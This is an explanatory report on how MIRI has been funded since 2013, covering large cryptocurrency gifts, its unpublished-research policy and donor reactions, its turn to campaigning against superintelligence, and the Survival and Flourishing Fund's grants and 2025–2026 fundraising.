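Jed McCaleb made the first large cryptocurrency gift in 2013, in XRP, the currency of the Ripple network he had created. Luke Muehlhauser had asked McCaleb for advice on accepting XRP and learned that McCaleb was already thinking of giving some to MIRI. CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* put the gift at roughly $500,000, the largest in MIRI's history at the time. MIRI later wrote that the gift made up 33% of its 2013 contributions, which implies a value nearer $440,000.

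MIRI could not easily spend so much XRP at once. It converted some to dollars and bitcoin, sold some to supporters and kept a significant part as an investment. Muehlhauser said the gift would help pay for mathematicians to work full-time on Friendly AI.

The next large gifts came in 2017, as cryptocurrency prices rose. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced $1.01 million from an anonymous Ethereum investor, which had arrived in May and was again a record. Vitalik Buterin's gift came near the end of the December fundraiser. MIRI raised $5,849,500 that year, more than two and a half times its 2016 total:

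| Source, 2017 | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous Ethereum investor | $1,010,000 | 17% |
| Vitalik Buterin, in Ethereum | $764,970 | 13% |
| Christian Calderon, in bitcoin | $367,575 | 6% |
| Poker players' match, in bitcoin | $295,899 | 5% |
| Open Philanthropy | $1,250,000 | 21% |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $200,000 | 3% |
| Everyone else | about $1,960,000 | 34% |

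MIRI put the cryptocurrency share at about 42%, and the first four rows account for almost all of it. The true share may have been slightly higher. MIRI reported that 66% of the money from its December fundraiser was cryptocurrency, and adding the May gift would bring the year's share to about 45%.

Excluding cryptocurrency, MIRI raised about $3.4 million, one and a half times what it had raised in 2016. But much of that growth came from Open Philanthropy, which gave $750,000 more than the year before. Excluding both cryptocurrency and Open Philanthropy's money, contributions rose by only about a fifth.

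In 2018 cryptocurrency fell to 23% of contributions. Most of that probably came from one person, whom MIRI called "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2". This donor, based in Canada, gave $1.02 million through a fund that offered Canadians a tax advantage for supporting MIRI. Cryptocurrency prices were much lower during that year's fundraiser, and only about 6% of the money raised came from holders of cryptocurrency.

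### Hiring engineers

MIRI used the money to grow. In December 2017, MIRI (2017) told donors that it hoped to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. If it succeeded, it expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. It had earlier planned to grow slowly to 13 to 17 researchers and then stop.

MIRI wanted the engineers for new lines of research, which it described only in outline. It was looking for new foundations for optimisation, the process of searching for good solutions, and for forms of machine reasoning that people could inspect. It also wanted to run experiments on some problems in alignment, which means giving AI the goals its makers intend. All this required software, much of it written in the programming language Haskell. MIRI thought it could hire for this work more easily than for Agent Foundations, which had needed people who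 closely shared its researchers' sense of what was worth studying.

The 2017 money let MIRI run several research programmes at once, which it had wanted to do since 2015, when it could not support a large enough team. That year it also cut back the machine learning agenda that Open Philanthropy had hoped to rate more highly, because it found the agenda less tractable than its other work. The researchers working on it left.

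MIRI's spending rose faster than planned, from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to just over $3.75 million in 2018. Late in 2018, MIRI (2018) expected to spend $3.5 million that year, the amount it had forecast for 2019. Recruiting took the largest part of the extra money. MIRI ran eight all-expenses-paid workshops for programmers and spent about $170,000 on nine research interns. It also spent about $300,000 on securing and fitting out a larger office, and raised the pay of some staff who had been earning well below market rates.

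By December 2019, MIRI had hired eight research staff in two years, and a ninth was due to start in February, which would bring the team to 20 (MIRI 2019). It had spent about $6 million that year and projected $6.8 million for 2020. Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected and that he was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusions. He still expected more exciting results "reasonably soon".

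### Asking donors to fund unpublished research

Outsiders could see little of this work. MIRI had been withholding more of its results since early 2017, before the first of that year's large Ethereum gifts. In November 2018, MIRI's *2018 Update* made this a general policy, which it called "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

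One reason was that a better theory of how to make AI safe might also help people make AI more powerful. MIRI compared two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic tracks the largest possible rounding error in a calculation, which makes results more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's results were like that, it should publish them widely. But probability theory helped people invent modern machine learning. MIRI thought nobody could tell in advance which kind of result it would produce, so it favoured long delays.

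MIRI's other reasons for the policy concerned its researchers. Some had been holding back from ideas they might later regret sharing, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. MIRI also thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders would slow its work without helping them much. It recognised that the policy might disappoint people, and did not claim that its argument should persuade everyone.

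MIRI lost at least one regular donor because of the policy. The donor published a detailed review of AI safety organisations every December, comparing what each had produced with what it had spent. The 2018 review found that MIRI had published almost nothing that year, apart from a few works such as "Embedded Agency", an introduction to its Agent Foundations research. The reviewer accepted that some safety research might need to be secret, and did not want the need for money to push anyone into releasing dangerous ideas. But a donor who could not see a group's work could not tell whether the group was withholding dangerous ideas, had found nothing, or just enjoyed believing that it had important secrets.

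The reviewer suggested that large donors might read the secret research and vouch for it to others, but knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. After giving for many years, the reviewer gave nothing in 2018, mainly because of the lack of disclosure, but also because MIRI had a large budget and reserves.

In April 2019 a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund recommended giving MIRI $50,000. The manager's reasons, given in the fund's *April 2019* (2019), were mostly about MIRI's record. Its staff had worked on AI safety when doing so brought neither money nor status. The manager took this as a sign of integrity, and so expected MIRI often to be right even when its actions looked strange from outside. The manager also saw logical induction as some evidence that MIRI's methods could work.

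The two donors disagreed about how far to trust a group for its past work rather than its current results. Such trust is reasonable for a while, but it weakens with each year that the group publishes little. The manager also kept the grant small because MIRI already had solid funding and might gain less from extra money than other groups would.

MIRI's next fundraiser fell about $400,000 short of its goal. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy or could no longer judge MIRI's work, according to *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*. MIRI listed seven other possible causes and did not know how much each had mattered. These included donors waiting for a better Ethereum price and donors who had stopped earning to give so they could work directly on the problems they cared about.

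Chance may explain much of the shortfall. One to four large donors usually had a strong effect on the total, and in 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000. The fundraiser brought in about as much money, from about as many donors, as those of 2015 and 2016, before the policy and the cryptocurrency boom. But MIRI was spending more than three times as much as it had then, so the $601,120 would cover only about a month of its projected 2020 budget.

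### The gifts of May 2021

In May 2021 MIRI received its largest donation so far, again from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. The gift was 3,001 MKR, tokens that let holders vote on how MakerDAO is run, a project that issues a currency meant to hold a steady value. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829, or about $5,200 each. The five fundraisers from 2015 to 2019 had together raised about a third as much.

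MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* explains that the donor limited how fast MIRI could use the gift. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of it each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. The gift equalled 2.3 years of spending at the rate projected for 2020, but the limit meant it could cover only about 37% of spending at that rate in each of the first four years. It therefore gave MIRI a long period of security but did not pay for another rapid expansion.

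Buterin unexpectedly gave MIRI 1,050 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth $4,378,159, the day before the announcement. MIRI announced no limit on when it could spend the money. Together with the first $2.5 million from the MKR gift, this made about $6.9 million available in 2021, almost exactly MIRI's projected budget for 2020.

MIRI has given conflicting accounts of who donated the MKR. Its 2021 announcement identified the donor as the investor who had given $1.01 million in 2017, but its current list of largest contributors credits the investor who gave in 2018. The 2017 and 2018 gifts were nearly the same size, so either way the MKR donor had given about $16.6 million by 2021.

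Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency trading firm, gave a much smaller $132,226. The firm went bankrupt in November 2022 together with FTX, his exchange.

Buterin also made a much larger gift in 2021, to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), another nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. The creators of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, had sent him a huge number of their coins without asking. He sold some and gave FLI about half of the rest, expecting it to raise $10 million to $25 million from them. It raised about $500 million. In a March 2026 post, Buterin objected that FLI had turned to "cultural and political action as a primary method" (quoted in Malwa, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*).

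When he gave the coins, FLI had shown him a plan covering all the major risks to humanity's survival. He now called its approach to preventing engineered diseases "very fragile", because people can get around the safeguards in AI models. He feared this approach would lead to a ban on open-source AI, and then to support for a single company's global dominance. But he praised FLI's research on avoiding concentrated power, and an FLI declaration that drew support across the political spectrum. None of the remarks Malwa quoted concerned MIRI.

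## Who pays now that MIRI campaigns against building superintelligence?

MIRI has made much the same turn towards politics that Buterin disliked at FLI. It now mainly warns the public about superintelligence and works on how governments could stop companies from building it. A few very large donors pay for most of this, as they did for the research. MIRI raised about $16.3 million in its December 2025 fundraiser and early 2026. Moskovitz gave $10 million, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Jaan Tallinn gave $1.6 million through SFF. About 350 other donors gave the remaining $1.8 million.

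### From research to public warning

MIRI began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022, and moved into communications and policy work in 2023. In a funding update at the end of 2024, MIRI explained that alignment research, at MIRI and across the field, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

This argument holds even if the research could eventually succeed, as long as it would come too late. Soares had told Dewey in 2017 that developers would find it very hard to work out missing theory near the end of a project. MIRI now thought that the leading AI companies were racing towards superintelligence while much of the theory was still missing. It concluded that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend research on the most advanced systems. It continued a small amount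 of alignment research and put most of its effort into arguing for a suspension.

By late 2025 MIRI had a communications team of about seven people, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and a Technical Governance Team. The governance team studied questions such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power that companies use to develop frontier AI, and it helped draft an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. That year Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argued that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, but MIRI (2025) told donors that it had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned.

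MIRI worried in its 2024 update that it might lose old funders, because it didn't know how many of the people who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also support communications and policy. Someone who gave because of its work on logical induction had no particular reason to pay for a publicity campaign. But MIRI also thought the new work might be easier to fund, because more people had heard of the danger and MIRI now had a much simpler argument, that nobody should build superintelligence because nobody is ready to.

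The new work was also easier for donors to see than the unpublished research had been, though not at first. One reader complained that the 2024 update contained barely any details of what MIRI had done that year. A member of the communications team replied that MIRI had spent much of the year hiring and working on projects it would announce later, and that donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal. During the 2025 appeal, another employee, giving a personal view, wrote that MIRI suited donors who would pay for a range of risky experiments, and that those who wanted a specific, known product should give it less.

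### Living on savings

MIRI ran no fundraiser between December 2019 and December 2025. It could go without one because it received large gifts and grants in 2020 and 2021, and because it shrank. Its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, to $5.4 million in 2022. The largest 2021 cryptocurrency gift made $2.5 million a year available until 2024, a little under half of MIRI's spending even in the year it spent least.

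MIRI kept most of its reserves in US and foreign stocks and bonds. It had planned a fundraiser for 2024 because it expected its reserves to fall below two years of spending, the minimum it aims for. But markets rose that year, and MIRI spent about $5.6 million, less than it had expected. It projected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years, and called off the fundraiser.

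The reserves then fell quickly. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and to finish the year with $10 million if it received no more donations. If its projection for the end of 2024 was right, new gifts and investment gains had replaced only about $1 million of that spending, and the rest came from reserves.

MIRI projected a 2026 budget of about $8 million, or more than $10 million if it grew quickly. Outreach would take $3.2 million, research $2.3 million and operations $2.6 million. Because MIRI counts most of its governance work as research, little of the $2.3 million was for the kind of mathematics that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. Two years at $8 million would require $16 million in reserves. MIRI was $6 million short, so it set that as its fundraiser's goal.

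### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, was already backing SIAI in December 2010, when he and Evans matched other people's gifts. He later helped found FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, Kahn (2020) traced Tallinn's concern about superhuman AI to his experience as an early investor in the London company DeepMind. This is doubtful because DeepMind started only in 2010, so he was probably worried before he had learned much from the investment.

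When discussing a gift to another AI company, Tallinn told Kahn that he thought transparent AI systems were already useful, and that transparency "might make it much safer to deploy something that is smarter than us". This reasoning supports funding safety research in general rather than MIRI in particular. He also said that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, and that he would have owed capital gains tax if he had sold it before giving. His giving may therefore depend on cryptocurrency prices, as much of MIRI's other income does.

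Some of Tallinn's money probably reached MIRI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity co-founded by Andrew Critch, a former MIRI research fellow. BERI gave MIRI $1.1 million between 2017 and 2020. In 2019 it also provided about $2 million to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). According to SFF, that money came from a BERI grants programme that Tallinn funded. The same programme likely funded BERI's grants to MIRI.

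Critch set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) with Tallinn's support. It holds some money of its own, but it mainly helps Tallinn, and sometimes other funders, decide where to give. A charity's application also requests an early payment, which SFF calls a speculation grant. People chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser decide on these requests. A charity that receives a speculation grant is guaranteed consideration in the next round, and SFF reports that more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one.

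A group of recommenders that changes each round then assesses the applications. Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollar to each charity would do and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. They discuss and revise these estimates. Tallinn estimates how useful it would be to let each recommender direct more of his money. Software combines all the estimates by simulating many ways he could delegate the money. He can adjust the results before settling the grants. A round takes six to eight months.

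Each SFF recommender directs part of the money and can support a charity that the others would pass over. One enthusiastic recommender can therefore do more for a charity at SFF than on the committee that set Open Philanthropy's later grants, where sceptics lowered the average.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had twelve recommenders, six on a main track and three on each of two smaller tracks, for fairness and freedom. The Freedom Track looked for ways to keep AI from concentrating authority, although its recommenders could support any eligible charity. They accounted for $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended for MIRI, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The main track, whose recommenders included Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, added $46,000, less than 3% of the total. The Fairness Track allotted MIRI nothing, as did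 a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's estimates.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists these grants to MIRI for its own work:

| Round | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2020 | $340,000 | Tallinn $280,000, Jed McCaleb $40,000, SFF's own fund $20,000 |
| Second half of 2020 | $543,000 | Tallinn |
| 2024 | $54,000 | Tallinn |
| 2025 | $1,607,000 | Tallinn, as a match |
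| Total | $2,544,000 | |

MIRI credits SFF with $3,372,000, which is $828,000 more. Part of the difference may be money that MIRI received for other projects and passed on. From 2019 to 2023, AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop, received $1,320,000 from SFF's rounds through MIRI. MIRI's ranking seems to count such money. Its total for Tallinn's direct gifts rose by $546,000 between November 2021 and April 2026, which is exactly the amount of one of the AI Impacts grants, made from Tallinn's money in 2022. The unexplained increase in Open Philanthropy's total over the same years may have a similar cause.

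These overlaps make it hard to say how much Tallinn has given. MIRI's figures for Tallinn, SFF and BERI add up to $6.1 million, or about $4.7 million without the $546,000 and the unexplained $828,000. If BERI's grants were his money, his support for MIRI's own work is probably between those totals, which would make it similar in size to Buterin's.

### The 2025 fundraiser

MIRI hoped to raise $6 million, with $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million from SFF's match. Donors gave $514,853 before Christmas Day and $1,287,584 in the last week of the year, including $582,427 on 31 December. Their donations totaled $1,802,437, and the match brought the total to $3,409,437, about 57% of the goal.

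MIRI called the drive the largest in its history, which is true only if the match is included. In December 2017, donors gave at least $2.2 million, not counting the poker players' match. Cryptocurrency was booming then, but prices were falling in late 2025, and MIRI thought this might have reduced gifts.

The results partly answered MIRI's question about its old supporters. It counted 155 returning donors, who gave 62% of the money, an average of about $7,200 each. Another 195 people gave for the first time, an average of about $3,500 each. The donors MIRI thanked for gifts of about $5,000 or more included Evans, who had been giving since at least 2004, as well as Schwall and Borgeson. MIRI had therefore kept some of its most committed individual donors through the change of direction. But the drive drew about as many people as the one in 2017, despite a bestselling book and interviews that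 had reached millions.

SFF matched gifts one for one, and any money MIRI failed to claim would go back to Tallinn, so the donors as a group brought in $1.6 million in matching funds that MIRI would otherwise have lost. Some matching offers add nothing to what a charity receives, because the matching donor would give the full amount anyway.

MIRI may have gained less from the arrangement than this suggests. SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025 and wanted charities to find more supporters, so its software favoured applicants who agreed to them. If MIRI had refused, it would probably have received a smaller grant without the matching condition. Someone who worked part-time for SFF guessed that the difference would have been small. If so, MIRI accepted some risk of losing the money for a modest increase.

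The effect of a single gift on SFF's match depended on what everyone else gave. The final count passed the sum needed for the full match by about $195,000, so losing any one gift smaller than that would not have reduced the match. Donors could not have known this. A week before the deadline, MIRI had less than a third of what it needed, and its first count in January came to only just over $1.6 million. Late payments and employers' contributions later raised the total.

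### The gifts of early 2026

By MIRI's first count, its fundraiser fell about $2.8 million short of its goal, so MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. In January a donor offered $2.9 million, enough to complete the fundraiser.

MIRI did not name this donor, but its list of largest contributors includes an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2026. The investor appears between Buterin, who has given $5.4 million, and Tallinn, who has given $1.6 million. A gift of $2.9 million would fit there, so the investor is probably the January donor. If so, a cryptocurrency investor made up the shortfall in a drive that falling cryptocurrency prices may have hurt.

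Moskovitz's $10 million gift came shortly afterwards and was larger than any of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers had decided on those grants, whereas MIRI credited the new gift to Moskovitz personally. MIRI gave no reasons for the gift, and Moskovitz does not seem to have stated any in public.

Later in 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main round, which came to $63.6 million. The round allotted $480,000 of his money and $1,017,000 of Tallinn's to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. It also allotted $3,011,000 of Moskovitz's money to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and $1,168,000 to a foundation that works on extending human life. Moskovitz was evidently willing to fund campaigns against building superintelligence, but his giving was too varied to show that he shared MIRI's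 view that everyone will die if someone builds it.

The two gifts and the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Added to the $10 million MIRI had expected to have left, they would bring the total to about $26 million, or a little over three years of spending at the projected rate. MIRI said it could now hire and make ambitious plans with much more confidence. By November, according to its updates, it had started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis.

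SFF's 2026 round included no grant for MIRI's own work. Charities must reapply for each round, and MIRI needed the money much less than it had a year before. Tallinn and Moskovitz did use MIRI to pass on $351,000 to AI Impacts and $500,000 to a research programme led by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat. MIRI planned to publish its audited accounts for 2025 in late 2026. They will cover the December fundraiser but not the two large gifts, which belong in the 2026 accounts.
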